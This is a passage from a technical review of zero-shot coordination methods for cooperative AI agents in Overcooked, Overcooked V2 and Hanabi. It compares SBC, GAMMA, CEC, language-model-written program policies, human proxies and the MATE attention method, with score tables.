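Here R is the normal reward, d is the distance between the new state and a penalised state, and the sum is over all penalised states. The weight α sets the size of the penalty, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. In Overcooked, a neural network turns each state into a list of numbers, and d is the distance between two such lists.

Training repeats these steps:

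1. Pick one or more penalised states from those that have come up in earlier games.
2. Train a "blocking-aware" policy with its own copy to maximise R′. It receives the penalised states as input, so one network can play many different partners.
3. Train the cooperator to maximise R, with either its own copy or the blocking-aware policy as partner. The cooperator gets no information about the penalised states.

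Penalising an essential state, such as picking up a dish, could produce a partner that can't cook. SBC therefore estimates how much each penalty lowers the expected score, ΔV, and picks each state with probability proportional to e^(−β·ΔV). At first β is 0, so all states are equally likely. By the end β is 1, and a state whose penalty lowers the score by 3 points more than another's is about 20 times less likely to be picked.

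Like Hidden-utility Self-Play, SBC gives partners their own reward, but designers don't have to list events by hand. It also borrows E3T's random actions and prediction of the partner. With the blocking-aware partners removed, SBC's average cross-play score matched E3T's in each of the five kitchens, so the gain over E3T came from those partners. SBC therefore supports the idea that varied tasks can produce varied partners, but it doesn't show that an agent can do without varied partners.

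### A direct comparison with GAMMA

The SBC paper compares SBC directly with both GAMMA and CEC. In the first test, four agents start in the centre of a grid and must each reach a different goal, which they can do in 24 ways. Self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves but only 77 with agents from other training runs. In the same cross-play test, GAMMA scored 146, FCP 236 and SBC 957. CEC was not tested on this game because it needs a way to generate new environments.

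SBC beat GAMMA and CEC in cross-play in all five original Overcooked kitchens. In Counter Circuit, for example, SBC scored 168, GAMMA 74 and CEC 52. CEC lost to GAMMA in Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination but beat it in the other three kitchens.

The researchers then had 40 people each play 35 one-minute games, one with each of seven agents in each of the five kitchens. SBC scored highest with people in all five kitchens (p < 0.001) and had the highest rating for teamwork. The table gives average cross-play scores over the five kitchens and the average number of soups delivered per game with people.

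| Method | Training steps | Cross-play score | Soups per game with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 30 million | 154 | 1.2 |
| FCP | 30 million | 224 | 1.4 |
| Maximum entropy | 30 million | 108 | 2.1 |
| E3T | 30 million | 126 | 2.6 |
| GAMMA | 100 million | 153 | 1.4 |
| CEC | 3 billion | 156 | Not reported |
| SBC | 30 million | 279 | 2.9 |

Cross-play scores did not predict well how these agents would do with human partners. SBC's cross-play score was more than twice E3T's, but teams of SBC and a person delivered only 0.3 more soups per game than teams of E3T and a person. FCP beat E3T in cross-play in every kitchen, but its teams with people delivered about half as many soups as E3T's.

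SBC beat GAMMA by a wide margin with people, but this version of GAMMA may have been weak. In Asymmetric Advantages, it scored 240 in cross-play, while plain self-play scored 499. In Liang and colleagues' own trial, GAMMA agents trained on simulated populations averaged about three to four soups a minute in Counter Circuit, one of the hardest kitchens. In the trial with SBC, GAMMA averaged 1.4 across all five kitchens. Differences in game speed or in how the researchers counted deliveries could explain part of this gap.

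SBC also had an advantage in tuning. Its designers used cross-play scores to choose α and the number of penalised states separately for each test kitchen, while each rival used one set of settings for all five. Both SBC and GAMMA trained in the kitchens where they were tested, whereas CEC trained a single agent on generated kitchens. That agent took about 44 hours to train, compared with two and a half hours per kitchen for SBC, so CEC takes less training time overall once a designer needs an agent for more than about 18 kitchens.

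SBC had the fewest collisions per soup delivered, but this measure partly reflects the score. If two teams collide equally often and one delivers twice as many soups, that team has half as many collisions per soup.

Neither CEC nor SBC uses recordings of people, so neither can learn conventions specific to people. If most people walk clockwise round Counter Circuit out of habit, an agent trained on human games could choose the right direction from the first step, while one trained with CEC or SBC could only watch the person and give way.

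## Overcooked V2 and policies written by language models

In the original Overcooked kitchens, both cooks can see everything. Gessler and colleagues argue that these kitchens are a poor test of zero-shot coordination in the strict sense, because most failures there occur when an agent reaches a situation it never saw in training. They illustrate this with a small guessing game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of N buttons, numbered from 0. If she presses button a, bulb 2a lights up for a cat and bulb 2a + 1 for a dog. Bob sees the bulb and has to name the pet. An even number always means a cat and an odd number a dog, so the players don't need to agree on anything. When Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs in self-play, however, each Bob got used to the buttons his own Alice pressed and failed with the other Alices. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random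 scored perfectly with all of them.

### How much of the failure is unfamiliarity?

To find out whether the same thing happens in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents in the original kitchens. At ten points during training, they paired every agent with every other, recorded the games and saved every tenth state. Each agent then continued training with a copy of itself, starting its games from these saved states. The agents could therefore practise getting out of the situations that mixed pairs produce without ever training with one another.

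This raised average cross-play scores from 96 to 198 points in Coordination Ring, from 138 to 193 in Forced Coordination and from 59 to 140 in Counter Circuit. Ordinary self-play agents already worked well together in the other two kitchens. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original game is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination.

The evidence supports a slightly weaker claim. Self-play scores also rose, so cross-play scores were still 71 points lower than self-play scores in Coordination Ring and 44 points lower in Counter Circuit. The ten agents also drew their starting states from one shared collection, so their training runs were not fully independent. Some of the gain may therefore come from agents learning similar behaviour.

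The criticism also matters less for work with human partners. Gessler and colleagues accept that the original game is a challenging test of ad hoc teamwork, where partners vary more in skill and strategy. People constantly put agents in unfamiliar situations. For example, when players in an online demonstration of the 2019 agents left plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or repeatedly picked up and put down the same onion. An agent that can handle such situations is useful even if it has learned nothing about conventions. But good scores in these kitchens do not show that an agent can communicate with a stranger, because the game rarely requires communication.

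### Hidden recipes

Overcooked V2 makes communication necessary. Each cook sees only two tiles in every direction and starts in a random place. The game picks one of two recipes, each made from three of the same ingredient, and only a cook standing near a display can see which recipe it picked. In the new kitchens, one cook has access to the display and the other has to find out the recipe another way. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20, so guessing earns nothing on average.

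The new kitchens come in three kinds, each with a simpler and a harder version:

- **Demo Cook.** The cook who knows the recipe can show it by putting the first ingredient in the pot.
- **Grounded Coordination.** A button reveals the recipe for a short time, at a cost of 5 points.
- **Test-Time Protocol Formation.** There is no button, but the game signals when a delivery is correct. The cooks have to use this feedback to agree on a code while they play.

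Suppose that, in the third kind of kitchen, the informed cook puts an item on the left counter for one recipe and on the right counter for the other. Two agents from separate runs have a 50% chance of having learned opposite codes. If neither ever changes its code, those pairs get every dish wrong, and the average over all pairs is zero. If the second cook reverses its reading after a wrong delivery, only the first dish is at risk. Over ten deliveries, the expected score is then

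0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × (9 × 20 − 20) = 180

But if the informed cook also reverses its code after a wrong delivery, the two stay mismatched all game and the average is zero again. The same thing happens to two copying agents in the two-letter game. The cooks therefore need a way to settle who adapts as well as what the signals mean.

In these kitchens, agents trained with plain self-play did much worse with partners from other training seeds than with their own copies. In Demo Cook Simple, they averaged 172 points with their copies and 36 in inter-seed cross-play. In the simpler Test-Time kitchen, they averaged 145 with their copies and −81 in cross-play, or about four more wrong dishes than right ones per game. Scores can fall this far because the game draws a new recipe only after a correct delivery, so a cook that misreads the signal may repeat the same wrong dish until time runs out.

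The starting-state method that had worked well in the original kitchens raised the cross-play score to 112 in Demo Cook Simple but only to −55 in the simpler Test-Time kitchen. Other-play, which swapped the two ingredients at random during training, scored 47 and −3 in the same two kitchens. FCP scored 1 and 6, though its population came from only eight self-play runs. Gessler and colleagues concluded that these kitchens require new algorithms that adapt during play, and left tests with people to future work.

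### A policy written as a program

In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues reported much higher scores from general-purpose language models that wrote the policies as computer programs. They used coding agents, which are language models connected to tools for editing files and running code. The procedure was as follows:

1. The coding agent receives a description of the game, a template for the program and a way to run test games. It has no access to the game's source code or the internet.
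2. Its instructions are to score as well as possible with partners from other, independent runs, and to treat self-play only as a check on basic competence.
3. It writes a program, runs it with a copy of itself, examines the results and revises the program, for up to two hours.
4. It chooses the version that it expects to do best with unknown partners. That program then plays without any further help from the language model.

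The language model's weights stay fixed, so all the learning happens through edits to the program. Chirra and colleagues ran each model six times per kitchen, starting afresh and wording the instructions differently each time. They then tested all pairs of the resulting programs.

The table gives average self-play scores followed by inter-seed cross-play scores. OpenAI developed the GPT-6 Astra model, and Anthropic developed Claude Fable 5.1. The self-play and FCP results come from Gessler and colleagues.

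| Kitchen | Self-play | FCP | Maximum entropy | GAMMA | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 / 36 | 22 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 4 / 4 | 198 / 191 | 200 / 196 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 195 / 40 | 45 / 13 | 10 / 11 | 13 / 4 | 213 / 211 | 212 / 203 |
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 / −55 | 64 / 46 | 2 / 4 | 9 / 7 | 138 / 137 | 134 / 134 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 / −12 | 86 / 6 | 82 / 83 | 23 / 17 | 152 / 150 | 158 / 130 |
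| Test-Time Simple | 145 / −81 | 35 / 6 | 7 / 4 | 4 / 7 | 161 / 155 | 174 / 172 |
| Test-Time Wide | 194 / −30 | 95 / 23 | 12 / 10 | 24 / 10 | 214 / 177 | 231 / 218 |

Fable's programs averaged between 130 and 218 points in cross-play, far above every earlier method in every kitchen. In the Grounded Coordination kitchens, agents trained by plain self-play scored higher when paired with their own copies, probably because they had invented private signals that let them avoid the penalty for pressing the button. The language models' programs pressed the button despite the penalty, and an unfamiliar partner could understand them.

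### What GAMMA's scores mean

GAMMA scored only 4 to 17 in cross-play, but it also scored only 4 to 24 when paired with copies of itself, or about one correct dish per game at most. Its agents had hardly learned the task, so we can infer little from these scores about whether its generative model covers the right range of partners.

Gessler and colleagues suggest that FCP's self-play scores were low partly because a cooperator does not normally train with a copy of itself. This could have lowered GAMMA's scores too. The training partners may also have been poor. The maximum entropy agents hardly cooked in five of the six kitchens, and a generative model fitted to games like theirs would have few finished dishes to learn from.

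The game with four agents and four goals in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* is a better test of GAMMA's coordination than Overcooked V2. GAMMA scored 942.5 there in self-play but low in cross-play, so its agents had mastered the task but could not work with one another. A useful comparison in Overcooked V2 would first need a version of GAMMA that can cook there, as it can in the fully visible kitchens where it did well with people.

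### How the programs adapt

The policies are programs, so Chirra and colleagues could read them to see how they work. In Demo Cook Simple, a program by Claude Opus 5 has the informed cook start the right soup, while the other cook looks in the pot and fetches more of the same ingredient. In a Grounded Coordination kitchen, one of Astra's programs estimates how fast its partner adds ingredients and times its use of the button to match.

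The programs for the Test-Time kitchens are more elaborate. In one of Fable's programs, the cook considers 17 explanations of its partner's signals, including that they mean nothing, and updates the probability of each explanation after deliveries. The informed cook keeps to a fixed code, which prevents both cooks from changing at once.

In one of Astra's programs, both sides adapt. The informed cook keeps a probability for each way its partner might read its markers. In a simplified version, suppose it thinks that a marker is equally likely to mean onion, broccoli or nothing to its partner. The program assumes that the partner will start an onion soup with probability 0.98 in the first case, 0.02 in the second and 0.35 in the third. If the partner does start one, the probability that the marker means onion to it becomes

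0.98 / (0.98 + 0.02 + 0.35) ≈ 0.73

Before each update, the program mixes 15% of its original beliefs back in so it can adapt if its partner starts reading the markers differently. TALENTS redistributes some of its weights for the same reason. After a second onion soup, the probability is about 0.87. The informed cook then picks the marker most likely to get the right dish made. If it changes the marker while a soup is under way, the other cook can take this as a correction and revise its reading.

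The coding agents' only official feedback came from self-play, but they could also write their own partners. Fable's notes on one run describe testing its program with several, in effect a small population of simulated partners, each chosen to expose a particular weakness. The partners each read or sent signals differently, and some could not decode the program's two-marker signal, so Fable added a rule for changing the signal when the pot stayed empty or the wrong ingredient went in. It then tried partners that moved at half speed, to check that slowness alone did not trigger the rule. The program remained incompatible with one type of partner, which counted markers and ignored their positions.

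### Did the models already know the answers?

The language models' training data may have included text about Overcooked V2, whereas the earlier methods started with no knowledge of the game. Chirra and colleagues therefore asked the models to name the six kitchens, draw them and explain the difficulty in each. No model drew any kitchen exactly, but Fable named all six and scored 66% of the available marks, while Astra named none and scored 10%.

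Despite this difference, Astra's programs averaged about 170 points in cross-play over the six kitchens and Fable's about 175, so knowing the benchmark seems to have had little effect. The test can't rule out that Astra had learned something useful that it did not produce when asked.

Chirra and colleagues also designed two new kitchens, Block Grid and Pipeline Cook. In cross-play, Astra's programs scored 66 and 77 and Fable's scored 64 and 75, compared with 31 and 36 for plain self-play. The self-play agents had learned both tasks, scoring 90 and 80 when paired with copies of themselves. These results make it unlikely that the models were relying on remembered solutions.

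The models could still be relying on general knowledge, such as the idea that someone who puts broccoli in a pot wants broccoli soup. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that such shared knowledge may help independent runs agree, and point out that people also draw on a common understanding of what actions mean. The models' understanding could therefore help them work with human partners if it matches people's. Inter-seed cross-play cannot show whether it does, because six runs of one model share the same knowledge whether or not people do. Pairing programs written by different models is a somewhat harder test. Mixed pairs from the four strongest models still beat the best earlier cross-play scores, and Astra with Fable scored highest.

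The instructions also mattered. When Chirra and colleagues told the models to maximise self-play instead, the more capable ones wrote policies that scored higher with copies of themselves but had a wider gap between self-play and cross-play. A strong model can therefore write a policy that relies on private conventions as easily as one that works with unfamiliar partners.

### Weaker models and first attempts

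Less capable models did worse, especially where the cooks had to develop a code during play. The table gives cross-play scores for four of them.

| Model | Demo Cook Simple | Grounded Coordination Simple | Test-Time Simple | Test-Time Wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85 | 82 | 8 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 101 | 130 | 57 | 73 |
| GPT-5.5 | 125 | 101 | 33 | 195 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 174 | 116 | 53 | 83 |

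Luna did little better than the earlier methods in Test-Time Simple and worse than FCP in Test-Time Wide. In Demo Cook Simple, Luna and Sonnet 5 each scored below the 112 points that Gessler and colleagues reached with varied starting states.

Much of the strongest models' success came before any testing. Programs that Astra wrote in a single step, without running any games, had higher cross-play scores than the strongest reinforcement learning method in nine of ten settings across Overcooked V2, Hanabi and Yokai, another cooperative card game. Revision still helped in most cases. It raised Astra's score from 119 to 155 in Test-Time Simple, though in Test-Time Wide the single-step programs averaged 185 and the revised ones 177. Self-play feedback can show that a cook gets stuck, but it gives no direct information about how unfamiliar partners behave, so the models had to work that out themselves.

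### Hanabi and partners trained on human games

None of the cooking results involves human behaviour, even recorded. Hanabi research can approximate it more closely because far more recordings of human play exist. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built human proxies from 101,096 two-player games on a Hanabi website. Their benchmark, AH2AC2, lets researchers test an agent with these proxies in 1,000 games over the internet. The proxies are not public, so nobody can train an agent with them. Researchers can download only 1,858 of the two-player games.

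Behaviour cloning alone made fragile partners, even with all this data. In Hanabi, a team that makes three mistakes scores zero, and this happened in 11% and 18% of the games that the two cloned policies played with their own copies. Dizdarević and colleagues therefore went on to train each clone in self-play, with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. The training loss was

(1 − λ) · (self-play loss) + λ · KL(clone, proxy)

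After this, fewer than one game in 500 ended in zero. The proxies matched the recorded human move 63% of the time, slightly less often than the clones did, and gave hints about as often as people. This is good evidence that they still play like the people in the recordings. The people in the recordings all used the H-group conventions, an extensive set of agreements about what hints mean. For example, if a hint marks a 2 that a player would normally discard next, the player should keep it. The proxies may therefore be poor stand-ins for people who have never learned these conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues say that the proxies must ultimately be checked in games with people.

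Population methods did poorly in their first results. FCP, trained with 144 frozen partners, averaged 14.01 points with the proxies. Off-belief learning, which uses no human data, averaged 21.04. It trains each policy to interpret earlier moves as if a fixed reference policy had made them, which prevents the players from developing private codes. An agent trained with a clone of the players in the 1,858 public games scored 19.41. When the clone was trained on the full dataset, the same method reached 22.59, close to the 22.76 that the proxies averaged themselves. The large amount of human data clearly helped, though this agent also had the usual advantage of training with a clone from the same source as the proxy.

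### Programs, conventions and a hybrid

Hanabi players often agree on conventions before they start, even if they have never played together. Chirra and colleagues gave some of their coding agents a written guide to the first level of the H-group conventions. This relaxes the condition that partners have no prior agreement, although they still have not practised together.

They tested the resulting programs with the AH2AC2 proxies and with the Will-Hanabi bot, a program from the Hanabi community that follows these conventions. They also built a hybrid, a neural network with memory that learns from self-play while imitating one of the programs. Its loss is

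L = L_self-play − 0.2 · E[log π(a_program)]

where a_program is the move the program would make in the same position and π is the network's policy. The program steers the network towards particular conventions, and self-play then teaches it to use them well. The table gives average scores out of 25.

| Policy | With its own copy | Inter-seed cross-play | With AH2AC2 proxies | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
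|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with extra randomness | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Fable, no guide | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Fable, with guide | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid based on Astra, with guide | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

Inter-seed cross-play scores can be misleading, as the first row shows. The method in that row rewards the policy for keeping its choices random during training. Its agents work almost perfectly with one another but score less than half as much with partners trained on human games. Fable's programs were much less compatible with one another but did far better with those partners.

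The hybrid scored highest with the proxies, at 21.8 points against 19.7 for off-belief learning, the best earlier method in the comparison. The size of this lead is uncertain, because Dizdarević and colleagues had measured 21.04 for off-belief learning. The proxies also scored about a point more with themselves in the newer tests, so the two teams may not have tested under the same conditions. The new comparison did not include the agent trained with a clone of the full dataset, which had earlier scored 22.59, more than the hybrid.

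The written guide greatly improved play with the Will-Hanabi bot but made no consistent difference with the proxies, where two of the four strongest models scored slightly higher with the guide and two slightly lower. The recorded players mix many H-group techniques, so a guide to the first level may describe only part of how they play.

No live person took part in any of these tests. Chirra and colleagues state that their results are not evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in real-world settings. They did compare the programs' scores with human scores in Yokai, a game where players secretly look at cards and move them into groups of the same colour. Fable's programs averaged 6.9 points in cross-play and Astra's 6.5, while pairs of people had averaged 5.7 over 25 games. Because those people had played with each other, the comparison is one of skill and does not show how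 well a person and a program would play together.

### Looking at the same thing

The coding agents' programs communicate through what the game allows, such as where a cook stands or what it carries. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) instead gives agents an extra channel. Its method, Mutual Attention for zero-shot TEaming (MATE), is modelled on how people follow each other's gaze to settle on an object.

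In MATE, each agent's network produces an attention map, which shows how much weight it gives to each part of the scene. At every step, the agent receives its partner's previous map as an additional input. Training combines this with other-play and an extra loss,

−Σₑ q(e) · log p(e)

Here p(e) is the share of the agent's attention on object e, and q(e) is a target that gives more weight to objects the partner will attend to sooner. For example, if each step of delay multiplies the weight by 0.9, a card the partner attends to now has weight 1 and a card it attends to in two steps has weight 0.81, or 55% and 45% of the total. The loss counts attention only on objects that matter to the task, so agents cannot reduce it by attending to the same irrelevant part of the scene.

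Benintendi and colleagues first tested MATE in a game where two players must pick the same card out of five. The players can point at cards for seven steps before each chooses privately. Other-play shuffles the positions and colours separately for each player, which prevents conventions such as "always pick red" but gives the players no other way to agree. Other-play scored no better than chance (0.2), while MATE averaged 0.87 with copies of itself and 0.82 in cross-play. Removing any one of other-play, the partner's map or the extra loss from MATE brought its cross-play score back to chance.

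MATE's advantage was smaller in Demo Cook Simple, the only Overcooked V2 kitchen tested. It averaged 132 points in cross-play and other-play averaged 117, a difference of about 1.4 standard errors. The cooks' fields of view overlapped in 262 of 400 steps on average, and only in a small area, so they had limited opportunity to use each other's attention. Claude Fable 5.1's programs had averaged 196 in the same kitchen without access to each other's attention.

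Other-play's 117 points are well above the 47 that Gessler and colleagues had measured. Benintendi and colleagues attribute the improvement to centring each agent's view on the agent, which stopped it from tying its habits to fixed places in the kitchen. Plain self-play also improved, from 36 in the original tests to 104 in theirs. Some of the failure in this kitchen therefore came from how the agents represented what they saw, much as unfamiliar states explained failures in the original game. Varied starting states had also helped here. The Test-Time kitchens, where the same remedy left cross-play well below zero, are stronger evidence that Overcooked V2 requires agents to work out a code together.

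MATE also needs a program that detects the relevant objects during training, and Benintendi and colleagues tested MATE only with AI partners. A person does not produce an attention map, though an eye tracker might supply something similar. The person would also need some way to see the agent's attention map, and would have to find it useful.
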